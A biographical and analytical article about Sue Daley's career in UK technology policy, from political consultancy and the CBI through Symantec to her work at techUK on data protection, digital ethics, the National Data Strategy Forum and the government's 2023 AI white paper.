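# Sue Daley: career in UK technology policy and role at techUK

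## From lobbying to cyber security policy, 2000–2014

Sue Daley is a British technology policy specialist who has represented companies' interests to government since 2000, with one break. She is director of technology and innovation at techUK, the UK technology industry's trade association.

techUK, which was called Intellect until November 2013, is a trade association. Companies pay to join it, and it represents their shared interests to government and the public. An undated profile of its chief executive by CSaP, the University of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, puts its staff at about 60 and its membership at more than 850 companies, over 500 of them small or medium-sized. Employees of member companies also sit on its committees. techUK's *Cyber Security Management Committee members* lists Carla Baker, who works on government affairs for the security company Palo Alto Networks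 and previously did so for Symantec, one of Daley's former employers.

Daley's field, government relations, involves following policy, explaining it to colleagues, and putting an organisation's case to ministers, officials and parliamentarians. The cyber security company NCC Group says the person who leads its government relations educates policymakers about cyber security and colleagues about politics, acting as an "interpreter" between technical and policy people.

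A trade association's spokesperson states a position that its members have agreed on or can at least accept. In *Sue Daley* (2019), a long interview that Richard Sharpe recorded for Archives of IT, a charity that collects the industry's history, Daley explained this rule by describing a mistake she had made. She had asked a colleague what to say about the problems in a particular field, sensed that the answer might be one-sided, and presented it as "our position" anyway. Other people in the field saw things differently. She did not say which employer she was working for at the time, but the story shows why a quotation that techUK issues in her name is fairly weak evidence of what she believes, because it mainly shows what the members would accept. The interview is better evidence but still imperfect, since Daley gave it at techUK's offices while on its staff. When Sharpe remarked on how nuanced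 her answers were, she said that this was part of her job and part of her.

The same interview, in which she looked back over nineteen years, is the fullest account of her early career. Documents from the time confirm some of it, mostly the Symantec period.

### GJW and the CBI

Daley started in January 2000 at GJW, a political consultancy in Westminster that handled government relations for companies. Her first job was parliamentary monitoring. She followed proceedings in Parliament and in Hansard, the official record of debates, reported to clients on whatever affected them, and helped with their campaigns. Her work covered passports for pets, health and social care, defence, and some telecoms.

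GJW then set up a team on e-business and e-commerce, and Daley moved to it. She told Sharpe that she joined as an account executive. *Sue Daley, Associate Director of Technology and Innovation, techUK*, a 2020 DataIQ profile in her own words, gives her title as account manager, which may only mean that she was promoted. The dotcom boom had recently collapsed, and banks, retailers and food companies were trying to work out how the internet would affect their supply chains and dealings with customers. The team also worked for clients on the government's auction of third-generation (3G) mobile licences. When Sharpe asked whether the bidders had paid too much, Daley did not answer directly, but called the sums unprecedented and said that the auction had led to today's mobile services. In these years GJW, which had been a small partnership, became part of Weber Shandwick, a much larger public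 relations group.

After a little over two years she went to the Confederation of British Industry (CBI), the employers' organisation, as a senior policy adviser. Sharpe put her time there at about four years. Her exact dates there are uncertain because these two periods, counted from January 2000, leave some months unexplained before her next job began in January 2007.

Much of the work concerned the CBI's e-business council. According to Broad's *CBI launches e-business council*, it began with 30 member companies, including Unilever and Thomas Cook, and would lobby the government and Brussels, conduct surveys and hold conferences. Daley remembered utility companies and retailers sitting round a table asking what the new technology would mean for them, while the government wanted to know what industry expected.

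Daley told Sharpe that she "helped run" the council, but according to the DataIQ profile she "managed the first ever e-business council". John Stewart of Barclays chaired the council, and Personnel Today reported Jeremy Beale's appointment as the CBI's head of e-business. "Helped run" fits that hierarchy better, though an adviser could well have managed the council's daily business under both men.

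Reports from the time also quote Beale rather than Daley. The All Party Internet Group's *Revision of the Computer Misuse Act* (2004), the report of an inquiry by parliamentarians, lists written evidence from the CBI and oral evidence from Beale. Howell (2005), in *Computer Misuse Act needs update says CBI*, covered a conference at which Beale spoke and the CBI pressed for changes to the same law. According to DataIQ, Daley's brief was information security, so she may have prepared some of this material, but neither document names her. MacEwan (2008), in the law journal article *The Computer Misuse Act 1990*, cites the CBI as saying that companies were unenthusiastic about prosecuting computer crime because a trial brought bad publicity and no compensation, and the culprit might well go free.

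The group had contacts well beyond Westminster. Powerbase's *CBI*, a wiki page that describes the group shortly after Daley left, lists among them the Home Office, the telecoms regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and the OECD, an association of mostly rich countries that compares and coordinates economic policy.

### Symantec

In January 2007 Daley joined Symantec, an American security software company that consumers knew for Norton antivirus, as government relations manager for the UK and Ireland. Symantec had government relations staff in Brussels but had never had any in Britain, so she had to build a strategy from scratch. She now represented one company with products to sell, after having to find positions at the CBI that suited utilities, shops and banks alike.

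Some of the early work was explaining terms. Businesses and politicians wanted to know what a botnet was (a large set of computers that an attacker has infected and directs together) and how the law treated it. Daley recalled that when she started, people were unsure whether the Computer Misuse Act covered denial-of-service attacks, in which someone sends a computer, or its connection, so much traffic that real users cannot get through. The 1990 Act made it a crime to gain unauthorised access to a computer or to modify its contents without authority, and a flood of traffic does not necessarily do either.

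The dispute was already several years old. In 2004, almost every industry respondent had told the All Party Internet Group that the Act was inadequate against such attacks, though few explained why. The group understood that this belief went back to advice from the Crown Prosecution Service in 2002. The government and many academic lawyers disagreed, and thought the modification offence broad enough. The group thought the answer depended on how the attack worked. An attacker who takes over many machines and installs software on them has modified those machines, and so has committed an offence whatever happens next. If the attack only fills a nearby link with useless traffic, an offence is much harder to show. The group thought it undesirable for guilt to depend on such a detail and asked for an explicit offence.

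In the Lennon case, which MacEwan discusses, a man bombarded his former employer with emails. The trial judge accepted that people are in effect authorised to email a machine built to receive email, and found no case to answer. A higher court held that he was wrong and sent the case back, but Lennon then pleaded guilty, which left the law unclear.

The Police and Justice Act 2006 replaced the modification offence with one of committing an unauthorised act with intent to impair the operation of a computer, or being reckless as to whether it would do so. The law firm Bristows (2006) dates royal assent to 8 November 2006, two months before Daley joined Symantec. New Law Journal's *Statwatch* (2008) reported another six-month delay in May 2008, and *The Police and Justice Act 2006 (Commencement No. 9) Order 2008* then brought the change into force on 1 October 2008. So Daley's memory is sound,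 because the old wording still applied for her first 21 months in the job even though Parliament had already passed the new offence.

Daley's main argument at Symantec was that security needs technology, properly trained people and sound procedures together. Software protects a company only if someone installs it properly and keeps it up to date, and it does little if staff do not recognise a risk or have no procedure to follow when something goes wrong. She told Sharpe that many organisations at the time thought a firewall and some antivirus software were enough.

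Two documents show Daley making this case at the time. The first is *UK Internet Security Issues*, posted on 4 September 2009 on the website of the UK Internet Governance Forum (UK IGF), which brings government, industry and civil society together to discuss internet policy. Asked to write about the main threat to the UK part of the internet, Daley declined to pick one. In 2008 Symantec had created more than 1.6 million new malicious code signatures, the patterns antivirus software uses to recognise harmful programs. That was over 60 per cent of all the signatures it had ever created. With criminals adapting at that speed, she thought it more useful to treat security as "a people, process and technology issue", and she compared what users needed to learn with being street-wise in a city at night.

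The second, *Socio-economic barriers to information sharing*, is a set of slides for a workshop of the EU's cyber security agency, with a copyright date of 2010. In it, Daley discussed why governments and companies hesitate to tell each other about attacks on critical networks. They may not trust one another, or may lack an agreed definition of a security incident. Companies also worry about liability if confidential data gets out. She proposed that sharing arrangements have a clear purpose and mandate, that participants be senior enough to make decisions, and that the law protect companies that take part. The three-part formula also appears in a list of the costs of setting up such arrangements.

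Daley told Sharpe that Symantec had been "ahead of the game" with this idea. Symantec may have been ahead of its customers, but specialists were already saying much the same. The All Party Internet Group warned in 2004 that a firewall can give home users a false sense of security, and in 2008 the lawyer MacEwan described security as a process, not a product.

Symantec also used the idea in a March 2008 memorandum to a House of Lords committee that wanted to make software companies liable for ineffective products. The company argued that security depends on processes, people and technology, and that a vendor does not control how a customer installs, configures and updates a program. Liability would therefore, in its view, put the whole burden on technology. The premise is reasonable, but the conclusion does not quite follow, because a law could hold vendors responsible for only the part they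 control.

Symantec's memorandum backed a central police unit for e-crime and a law obliging organisations to report breaches of personal data. Symantec argued that existing law governed how organisations collected, processed and stored data but did not address what should happen when data was lost or stolen. It also wanted a "safe harbour" so that companies with adequate security would escape penalties after a breach. Daley also supported breach notification in her 2009 post, writing that it would reward careful companies, let customers know what was happening to their information and show policymakers which measures worked.

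It is hard to say how much of this was her own thinking. The memorandum is unsigned, and although she held the UK post when Symantec submitted it, others also spoke for the company. When a Lords committee took evidence on large-scale cyber attacks in December 2009, GPSJ's *Should the military be more involved in protecting the internet* announced Ilias Chantzos, Symantec's director of government relations for Europe and Asia Pacific, as the witness.

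### Learning the subject

Daley had studied history and American studies, then international relations. When Sharpe asked what that could have taught her about cloud computing, she replied that she had learned by talking to business leaders and technologists about how they used the technology and where they thought it was going. She described herself as a "translator" who could explain to an MP, a parliamentary committee or a chief executive what something like an IP address or 3G would mean for them. She also called herself a "conduit", a word she used for the CBI as well.

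In the 2009 UK IGF post, Daley discussed whether IP addresses, the numbers that allow devices to find each other on the internet, are personal data. European courts had reached conflicting decisions on the question. Daley explained that an IP address does not identify anyone by itself but can help to do so when combined with other information. She added that data protection rests on a right to refuse to share data, and that someone who refuses to share an IP address cannot get online. She asked whom the classification would protect.

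A politician with no technical training could follow that. It is also a case for one side, and probably a convenient one for a security company, which has to handle IP addresses to trace attacks. "Conduit" therefore slightly understates the job. Learning about a technology from the companies that sell and use it also has a limit, because people who do so tend to learn the companies' view first.

### The break from policy

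Daley left Symantec in October 2012 and travelled for six months. When she returned, she looked at both policy and gym jobs, and in April 2013 she joined the health club chain Virgin Active, where she was a gym instructor and then a personal trainer with monthly sales targets. After about eighteen months, she missed the intellectual side of following where industry was going. techUK wanted someone to start a programme on cloud computing and data, and she joined in January 2015.

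She told Sharpe all this freely, but the usual short biographies leave it out. London Tech Week's *Sue Daley OBE*, TechTarget's *Sue Daley* and CogX's *Sue Daley* all give Symantec as her job before techUK. In the DataIQ profile, Daley mentions Symantec in one sentence and moves to 2015 in the next. Anyone relying on these would assume she stayed at Symantec about two years longer than she did.

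## Building techUK's work on data, cloud and AI, 2015–2020

According to DataIQ, Daley's first title at techUK in 2015 was head of big data, cloud and mobile. "Big data" was the fashionable name for very large datasets and the methods for analysing them, and cloud computing means renting storage and processing power over the internet instead of owning the machines. In the 2019 Archives of IT interview, Daley said she "re-joined" techUK, but her biographies give no earlier post there, so this was probably a slip.

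Her title changed often over the next four years. She was still head of big data, cloud and mobile in February 2016, when techUK (2016) congratulated her on appearing in DataIQ's Big Data 100, a list of influential people in the field. By late April, techUK was calling her head of cloud, big data and analytics. A January 2018 biography on the Zebra Project website describes her as leading work on cloud, data, analytics and AI. She became associate director for technology and innovation in 2019, before Sharpe interviewed her on 16 May.

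These titles are only a rough guide to what she did. In October 2016 she was head of "big data and analytics", a title that omitted cloud, though a press officer may simply have shortened it. She also worked on AI before her title mentioned it. She welcomed a House of Commons report on robotics and AI under that October title in techUK's *UK must take leadership in AI development and implementation* (2016), and techUK had already sent the MPs a written submission on the subject. By 2018 her title no longer included "big", and she told Sharpe that people now just said "data".

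The associate director's post was wider and, Daley told DataIQ, included making techUK the single point of contact for businesses, the media and government on data issues, from privacy law to whether the UK was "AI ready".

### The big data inquiry

Daley's first large task came within months, when the Commons Science and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, opened an inquiry into the opportunities and risks of big data in July 2015. She welcomed it in techUK's *Science and Technology Committee Launches Big Data Inquiry* (2015), saying that big data could raise productivity and create jobs, but that people first needed to understand what it was. techUK gave the committee written and oral evidence.

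Daley helped prepare the submission and summarised it for Sharpe in 2019. techUK had told the MPs that the UK was in a good position and that companies were already using information gathered over many years to tailor goods and services to their customers. It said that if public bodies did more of the same, they could respond faster to people's needs and base policy on data.

One obstacle was getting the public to trust organisations with their data. The EU was rewriting its data protection law at the time, and techUK wanted the new rules to support that trust. Another obstacle was a shortage of data scientists, as the industry was creating more jobs than it could fill. Organisations also needed to understand the security risks of holding so much information, and many lacked the infrastructure to use it well.

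Trust was the hardest of these in 2015. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee held its first session in the week of a data breach at the telecoms company TalkTalk. Much of its *Oral evidence* (2015) concerns care.data, a plan to copy patients' GP records to a central body, which NHS England had put on hold after loud protests. Dame Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian for health and care, told the MPs that one problem was not listening enough to the public. She also wanted careful explanation and a chance for patients to consent.

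In 2019, Daley put more weight on explanation. She thought much of the trouble with care.data came from failing to show people what sharing their data could do for them, such as helping doctors detect Parkinson's disease early. Her view had changed little since July 2015, when techUK (2015) quoted her on the importance of people understanding who has access to their data and how it is used. Poor explanation was certainly part of the problem, and by Caldicott's account GPs were unhappy about what they could tell patients. But better explanation persuades only people who would agree if they understood the plan, so those who understand it and still object need a way to refuse.

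The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The big data dilemma* covers much the same ground as techUK's submission, with chapters on opportunities, skills and infrastructure, data sharing, and data protection. According to Out-Law News' *Better use of 'big data' can boost UK productivity*, the MPs cited an estimate that most companies analyse only 12 per cent of their data, and wanted government and business to tackle distrust over privacy and security. In April 2016 the government responded by supporting a Council of Data Ethics within the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. techUK said the response echoed many of its points, and Daley called the council a chance for the UK to lead the world. The overlap is weak evidence of techUK's influence, because medical charities, the banks' association and others also gave evidence to the inquiry, and some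 of the problems, such as the skills shortage, were already well known.

### Ownership, law and ethics

When Sharpe asked who should own the data about him, Daley said this was the wrong question, though she heard it a lot. She said a lawyer and a politician may mean quite different things by ownership, and data "cannot essentially be owned like an umbrella or a bicycle". Her own name, for example, is tied to her and she uses it, but other people have it too, and she does not own it. She was concerned instead with the rights and controls people have over data relating to them, such as deciding when an organisation may use it, taking it back, or having it deleted. She thought the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that took effect in May 2018, was a great step towards this.

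There is good reason to think she was right about the umbrella. A thief who takes one leaves its owner without it, but a customer still has their address after a company copies it. Many facts also concern two people, and it is hard to say which of them would be the owner. But the answer also suits techUK's members. An owner can normally refuse to hand something over, or name a price. Under a system of rights and controls, a company can hold and use personal data as long as it follows the rules.

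Sharpe then posed a harder case, asking whether, if an interviewer had once made up quotations and had the record deleted, the next person he interviewed should be able to find out. After a long pause, Daley said that such things needed judging case by case, that the right to deletion covers information about the person requesting it, and that she was not sure the request would succeed. She then said that Sharpe was really asking what was fair or ethical, and where the law "begins and ends". The example is awkward for her view because the interviewer's control over his data leaves somebody else worse informed, and a list of individual rights does not settle whose interest should come first.

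Daley described law as the "bedrock" and digital ethics as a way to look for what the law has missed, including uses of data that nobody foresaw when it was written. For example, people may want to know whether they can understand and challenge a decision a machine has made about them. Sharpe objected that there would always be firms like Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that used data harvested from Facebook users, and that stopping them took laws, not ethics. Daley agreed that laws set out what companies should and should not do. She added that organisations still have to work out how to apply them, and that laws have to keep pace with the technology, so the debate could never become a "tick box exercise".

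She did not say how any gap should be filled. A new law would affect people very differently from a voluntary code adopted by companies. Her comments on social media suggest that she would want a strong case for a new law. Discussing the government's plans to regulate online harms, she said that any regulation had to be proportionate, based on risk and clear about its aim. She also asked whether regulation was the only answer, since education mattered too.

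In May 2018, techUK issued Daley's response to the same Commons committee's report on algorithms in decision-making, meaning the use of software to make or guide decisions about people. She accepted that bias in data, transparency and accountability were problems that "must be addressed". She asked the government to get its new advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, running as soon as possible. With the GDPR about to take effect, she also called for more resources for the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator.

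A trade association has reason to want a stronger regulator, because companies facing a new and complicated law need answers quickly. Daley said that the office should be able to work "at speed". She did not ask for a new law on algorithms or a new body with powers to enforce one. The government's 2023 AI white paper also relied on existing regulators.

### Jobs and the "sunny uplands"

Asked whether she worried about AI's effect on the number, quality and location of jobs, Daley declined to quote any figures, because forecasts in different reports ranged from heavy losses to plenty of new work. She expected the nature of many jobs to change, with software taking over repetitive tasks and people doing different work or doing it in a different way. If so, schools and employers had to start teaching the necessary skills straight away.

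This advice is sensible under almost any forecast, but it is too general to help much with the question Sharpe had asked. A person whose job disappears at 55 may get little from a better school curriculum, and training is only useful if there are enough jobs at the end of it. Daley did acknowledge that AI, though exciting to her, could be frightening to other people, and said that the industry needed to understand that.

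When Sharpe said the public sector lacked strategy, Daley disagreed, citing councils in Essex and Enfield that used chatbots to answer residents' questions at any hour. Sharpe then called techUK "a promotional lobbying operation" and said such bodies always presented the future as bright, while in real life his GP could not see his hospital records and billions had been wasted. Daley agreed that all was not well and named public trust as one serious problem and getting different systems to work together, for which techUK had drawn up a charter, as another. She said that industry could not solve these problems alone and that recognising them was a starting point.

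That was a real concession, but a fairly comfortable one, since she did not discuss the wasted billions or ask whether suppliers, some of them presumably techUK members, had been at fault. She was a little blunter in the DataIQ profile the following year, saying that facial recognition had raised tough questions and that the industry now had to find practical answers on fairness and accountability. She also warned that many firms did not yet have their data in digital form, or had it scattered across systems in varying quality, which left them in no position to benefit from AI.

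### Data after Brexit

After the 2016 referendum, Daley spent about two weeks on the phone to industry leaders, who had not wanted Brexit. She told Sharpe the calls were "a bit of a therapy session" for both sides. The main worries she remembered were access to skilled people from abroad, the loss of EU research funding, and the free flow of data. She said the free flow of data was the biggest concern for her and the companies she looked after.

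EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries outside the bloc, and Britain was about to become one. The simplest solution was data adequacy, a formal EU finding that another country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely. Without it, a company sending customer or staff records to Britain would need another legal safeguard, usually a special contract with the recipient. This can be a serious cost for small firms, which don't have the lawyers that large firms do.

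Daley ranked data above talent and funding because it affected every industry, including retailers, hotels, hauliers and car makers. She asked Sharpe to imagine a driverless car coming off a ferry in France and being unable to process its data there, or a traveller trying to book a room in Paris. These examples somewhat overstate the danger. The GDPR has an exception for transfers needed to carry out a contract with the customer, so the hotel booking would probably have gone through. A company that runs its payroll or customer database across several countries is a better example of her point.

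Sharpe remarked that officials can search a lorry at Dover but can hardly stop data coming through a fibre-optic cable. Daley did not address the point about the cable. She replied that the issue mattered as much to the EU as to Britain, that techUK had been arguing for the free flow of data since the referendum, and that the government had recognised how important an adequacy agreement was. Without adequacy, data would still have crossed the Channel, but some companies would have been breaking the law by sending it. She still listed adequacy among the industry's concerns in the 2020 DataIQ profile, and the European Commission granted it in June 2021.

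### The Digital Ethics Summit

The best-known product of these years is the Digital Ethics Summit, a one-day conference that techUK has held every year since December 2017. It grew out of work by other organisations. According to techUK's *Data at the Heart of the UK Digital Strategy*, the association belonged to a working group for a data governance review by the Royal Society and the British Academy, the national academies for science and for the humanities and social sciences. Daley told Sharpe that the Royal Society's paper had raised social and ethical questions that went beyond the law. Several groups were discussing these questions separately, and techUK wanted to bring the groups together.

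Daley recalled in *The fifth techUK Digital Ethics Summit* that techUK had booked space for seventy people and had to move the event when more than 300 registered. The government discussed its planned Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation there. The Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds social research, announced that it was creating the Ada Lovelace Institute to study the effects of data and AI on society.

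Sharpe credited Daley with starting the summit. Daley replied, "Yes, here at techUK", and described it as part of the association's job of bringing people together. In 2022 she wrote in *Digital Ethics Summit 2022* that "we first had the idea" in 2017, where "we" could mean her team, techUK or its partners. It is unclear whether the idea was originally hers, but she was very likely one of the summit's main organisers, because she ran the programme that covered AI and her remark about her blood pressure sounds like that of someone responsible for the event.

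In 2017 people were still asking what digital ethics meant. The 2018 summit covered practical effects on people's lives and other technologies, such as biometrics. By 2022 Daley was writing about how far organisations had put their principles into practice. At the ninth summit, in December 2025, techUK's deputy chief executive, Antony Walker, noted that the vocabulary had shifted from "ethics" to "assurance" and from "safety" to "security".

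Daley sat on the opening panel that year. techUK's *Unpacking the Digital Ethics Summit 2025* (2025) reports that the panellists said there was too little legal protection around companion AI (chatbots that people use as friends or partners) and too little understanding of AI on company boards. They also warned against rushing into legislation. techUK does not identify who made each point, so none can safely be attributed to Daley.

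Sponsorship evidently did not keep criticism of the industry out of techUK's 2024 Digital Ethics Summit. Microsoft was the headline sponsor, according to techUK's *Summit round up digital ethics summit 2024*. Computer Weekly's *Digital Ethics Summit 2024* opened with the argument that AI could deepen social inequality and concentrate power further, and that regulation should take account of this. However, all four companies listed as sponsors in 2026 had someone on that year's programme.

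techUK scheduled the tenth summit for 2 December 2026 in central London. In techUK's *Digital Ethics Summit 2026*, the association presents the day as a chance to ask whether the UK has the right institutions for AI, and whether the principles of the past decade have achieved what their authors intended. It says that three bodies it called for now exist: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the government's AI Security Institute, and the AI Assurance Consortium, which is working on a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for people who check AI systems.

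Even if techUK called for the Ada Lovelace Institute, it did not necessarily bring it about. The Nuffield Foundation announced the institute at the first summit, so it must have decided to create it beforehand, although techUK could have argued for something similar during the data governance review. Daley's 2018 comment does show her pressing for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which techUK leaves off the list. The government renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in 2024.

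techUK does admit in the programme that some "bodies and initiatives" have come to an end, possibly leaving gaps in the country's expertise and capacity, but does not name them. It is also unsure about its own successes. It says that a UK industry in AI assurance has emerged, as it predicted. (AI assurance covers the audits, tests and standards that people use to check and show that an AI system meets stated requirements.) Yet it lists as an open question whether assurance is the way to build public trust at all. The opening panel had "what did we miss?" in its title, and the organisers asked the closing one to consider which debates and initiatives had used up energy without achieving anything. Another session took up the effect of AI on work, with the general secretary of the trade union Prospect among the speakers. The choice techUK set out there, between better jobs on one side and displacement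 and loss of skills on the other, is close to the one Sharpe had put to Daley seven years earlier.

The programme does not list Daley as a speaker. Walker was due to open the day, and Tess Buckley, who manages techUK's work on digital ethics and AI safety, was the contact for its content. Daley may still have chaired a session, since the programme does not name the chairs, but no account of her speaking there appears to have been published by 5 December.

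## Director of technology and innovation and the AI white paper, 2020–2024

Daley became techUK's director of technology and innovation in 2020 or early 2021. Her 2020 DataIQ profile lists her as an associate director, but techUK's *Government launches its response to the National Data Strategy*, from 21 May 2021, gives her new title in full. That month DCMS, the department then responsible for digital policy, named "techUK director Sue Daley" as one of two chairs of a new forum.

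Her remit also grew beyond the cloud, data, analytics and AI work she led in 2018. A later techUK biography adds data protection, digital ethics, digital identity and the Internet of Things (everyday objects that connect to the internet).

### The National Data Strategy Forum

The government published the National Data Strategy, a plan for making better use of data across the economy and public services, in September 2020. According to UK Parliament's *Government response to the public consultation on the National Data Strategy* (2021), 282 people and organisations responded to a 13-week consultation on it. In its response, techUK recommended a forum where officials could work with industry and others. techUK's *The National Data Strategy Forum* (2021) reports that Daley and John Whittingdale, the minister for media and data, chaired the first meeting on 22 June 2021, which about 30 policy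 experts attended.

The Forum had no fixed membership and made no decisions. Its role was to "challenge and champion the strategy", according to DCMS's *National Data Strategy Forum*. After the first meeting, DCMS and the participants agreed on five workstreams. FE News' *National Data Strategy Forum* lists them as access to good data in every region, public trust, reform of data protection law, using data to cut carbon emissions, and measuring how the country uses data. The work consisted of regional events, case studies, calls for evidence and discussions with data centre operators.

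The work on trust resembled what Daley had said about care.data in 2019. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had called public trust "tenuous", because organisations were sharing data for useful purposes without most people knowing much about it. The government wanted to "rebalance the conversation" with examples of public benefit, alongside research into public attitudes. This approach has the same weakness as Daley's argument about explanation, which is that some people will object once they know more.

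In September 2021 the government opened a consultation on changing the UK's version of the GDPR. The Forum recruited organisations to hold discussions about it, including the consumer group Which?, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Daley's former employer, the CBI, and officials treated the write-ups as formal responses. techUK was thus helping to run the debate while lobbying in it. Its own response, *Data* (2021), mentioned its co-chairing of the Forum as one way it would continue the discussion with government. This dual role was public, and the Forum had no power to decide anything, but the position was unusual because most organisations that responded did not have a colleague co-chairing the Forum with the minister.

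techUK supported most of the proposals, including clearer rules on using personal data for research and for training AI. It opposed two of them. One would have let organisations charge people who ask to see the data held about them. The other would have removed Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions that a machine makes about someone without human involvement. techUK thought both could make it harder for people to exercise their rights. It also had a commercial reason for caution, since it wanted to keep the EU's adequacy decision, but it was still defending a legal limit on what its own members could do. Daley was one of three contacts named on the response, so it is impossible to tell how much of the position was hers.

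In November 2021, Daley said in *NDS Forum* that she was "increasingly excited" about what was to come (Daley, 2021). The five workstreams finished in summer 2022, and DCMS promised details of a further programme "in due course". According to her techUK biography, Daley remained co-chair until July 2024, the month of the general election. The last two years of the role may have involved much less work than the first.

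### The Future of Compute Review

Daley's other government role in these years was on the four-member expert panel for the Future of Compute Review, as techUK's *UK Future of Compute Review* confirms. The government launched the review in June 2022 to work out how much computing power the country would need over the next decade. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and vice president of research at Google, led it with the panel's support. The panel published its report, which included recommendations, on 6 March 2023.

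The government's Future of Compute Review made ten recommendations, according to Computer Weekly. The review panel found that the UK's public computing facilities were "fragmented" and lacked a long-term plan. It wanted national coordination, more capacity for AI, better training and international partnerships. It also called for immediate spending towards an exascale computer, which can do a billion billion calculations a second. A shared AI Research Resource would give academics some of the computing power that large companies already had.

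Nobody outside the panel can say which of these ideas came from Daley. She was probably useful to the panel because her job at techUK kept her in touch with companies that supply computing and companies that need it. Some of those companies would also gain from higher public spending.

The main criticism was that the panel had missed a chance to set conditions on how people use powerful computers. Whittlestone, Avin and three colleagues made it in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, though they welcomed the AI Research Resource. Four of the five worked at AI policy and risk institutes and one at OpenAI. They proposed tiered access to public computing, and a rule that AI companies report large training runs, the computations that produce a model. Companies might later need a licence for these runs. The point is a good one, because a government that pays for computing power can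 attach conditions without passing a law. Three weeks later, critics made a similar complaint about the AI white paper.

### What the white paper proposed

The government published "A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation" on 29 March 2023. techUK's *UK Government unveils its approach to regulating AI with White Paper* (2023), published the same day, summarises how the approach was meant to work.

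The government began by describing AI through two characteristics, autonomy and adaptability, instead of listing technologies. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have both and so came under the policy. It then set out five principles for any use of AI:

1. Safety, security and robustness. The system should work reliably, resist attack and not cause harm.
2. Appropriate transparency and explainability. People should know when an organisation is using AI, and the riskier the use, the fuller the explanation of its decisions should be.
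3. Fairness.
4. Accountability and governance. Somebody should be answerable for the system.
5. Contestability and redress. People should be able to challenge a harmful decision and have it put right.

Existing regulators would apply these principles in their own fields. For example, the financial regulator would deal with AI in lending, and the medicines regulator with AI in medical devices. The government chose this approach, known as context-specific regulation, over a single AI regulator.

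At first the principles would have no statutory force, because the government feared that new legal duties would hold back innovation. It would consider legislation later, "when parliamentary time allows". In the meantime, central government would support the regulators, check whether the system was working and run a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision.

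The government promised to respond to a public consultation within six months and to encourage regulators to issue guidance within twelve. It responded in February 2024, more than four months late.

### How far it followed techUK's advice

techUK said that the white paper "reflects techUK's recommendations" for a pro-innovation, coordinated and context-specific approach that took account of existing regulation. A year earlier, in techUK's *Governance for an AI future* (2022), the association had made four requests, which make it possible to check.

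techUK asked that any new rules not duplicate or contradict existing law. The white paper went further and left AI regulation entirely to existing regulators, so techUK was right on this point. techUK also asked the government to encourage a market in AI assurance, and the government promised a portfolio of assurance techniques, which it had developed with techUK. Ministers needed little persuading, since assurance was already one of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's three priorities in September 2021, when techUK welcomed the centre's new advisers.

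The white paper did much less to meet techUK's other two requests. techUK had wanted the government to sort AI models and uses into tiers by risk, with clear criteria and stricter requirements for the higher tiers. That is closer to the EU's AI Act than to the white paper, which has no tiers and leaves regulators to judge risk in each setting. techUK had also wanted clarity about when to deal with each risk, from planning and buying a system to using it. This matters because one company often builds a model, another adapts it and a third uses it on customers. The white paper mostly put off deciding which of them should be responsible.

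techUK therefore got about half of what it had asked for, and part of that was government policy before it asked. "Reflects" is a defensible word for this, provided nobody reads it as "results from". The claim is also selective, since it says nothing about the risk tiers.

### Daley's statements, March 2023 to November 2024

Daley commented on the approach several times over the next twenty months. In techUK's welcome statement on publication day, she supported a "context-specific, principle-based approach" and said that the government now had to build up regulators' capacity, expertise and coordination. This was the obvious practical problem, since a water or rail regulator may know its industry thoroughly but have nobody who can examine a machine learning system.

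Daley (2024) made the same point after the government's consultation response, writing in *The UK's strategy for AI regulation and responsible development* that "principles alone are not enough". She welcomed £10 million for regulators and £80 million for nine AI research hubs, but did not comment on the hubs receiving eight times as much as the regulators, who were expected to implement the government's policy.

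Daley also wrote in the article that AI technologies "may also require additional layers of regulation and oversight in the future". She had said nothing like this in the March 2023 welcome. She did not say which technologies she meant or what would show that more regulation was needed, and a trade association's members can easily accept a law that may be needed some day. Still, the statement was a real addition to her position, and it fits her 2019 view that law has to keep pace with technology. She named deepfakes and bias as short-term risks, and jobs and intellectual property as wider problems. She also called the government's approach "pro-innovation and pro-safety", while the white paper's title uses only "pro-innovation". The added reference to safety probably partly reflects the AI Safety Summit, which the government had hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

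By November 2024 she had moved on to how companies could apply the principles. She signed the foreword to techUK's *Ethics in Action* (2024), a guide to meeting the five principles through AI assurance and technical standards. (The foreword wrongly gives the white paper's date as 2024, perhaps through confusion with the consultation response.) Each principle states a result an AI system should achieve, and assurance provides evidence that it has done so. A company might test a model by trying to make it fail, or assess its likely effects before launch.

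In one of the case studies, Kainos, a technology company working for the Ministry of Defence's AI centre, held workshops in which a data ethicist led project teams through a system's possible benefits and harms. They asked what would happen if somebody used the system in a setting its designers had not intended, or misused it by accident. The teams used the answers to help decide what to test, and returned to the exercise at later stages.

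This sounds like good practice, but it is a supplier examining its own project, and techUK thanks its Digital Ethics Working Group for contributing case studies. Such examples can show that assurance is possible, but not how many companies use it or what happens when an assessment is unfavourable to a product that a company badly wants to sell. techUK also has a commercial interest in assurance, and its launch page cites a government projection that assurance could add over £6.5 billion to the economy within a decade.

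In her comment on the launch page, Daley again welcomed a "pro-innovation and pro-safety approach" and described the task as closing the gap between ethical principles and what organisations do. In the foreword, she again called for capable regulators that cooperate, and added that the UK's approach should work alongside international standards. The possibility of further regulation, which she had raised early in the year, does not appear in either November text.

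### The case that it was too light

Critics, including the Ada Lovelace Institute in July 2023, said the white paper gave regulators a task without the power or obligation to carry it out. The institute argued that large parts of the economy had no regulator able to apply the principles, or were covered unevenly by several regulators. The gaps were especially serious in the public sector, where people cannot go elsewhere if the department that pays their benefits makes a bad decision. Several bodies share oversight of schools and the police, and often no specialist regulator directly oversees a government department that uses AI to administer benefits or look for tax fraud.

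The principles' lack of legal force made this worse. A regulator short of money will put its statutory duties ahead of principles that Parliament has not enacted. Someone whom an AI system has treated unfairly cannot sue for breach of the principles either. They may have a claim under data protection or equality law, but only if that law covers their problem.

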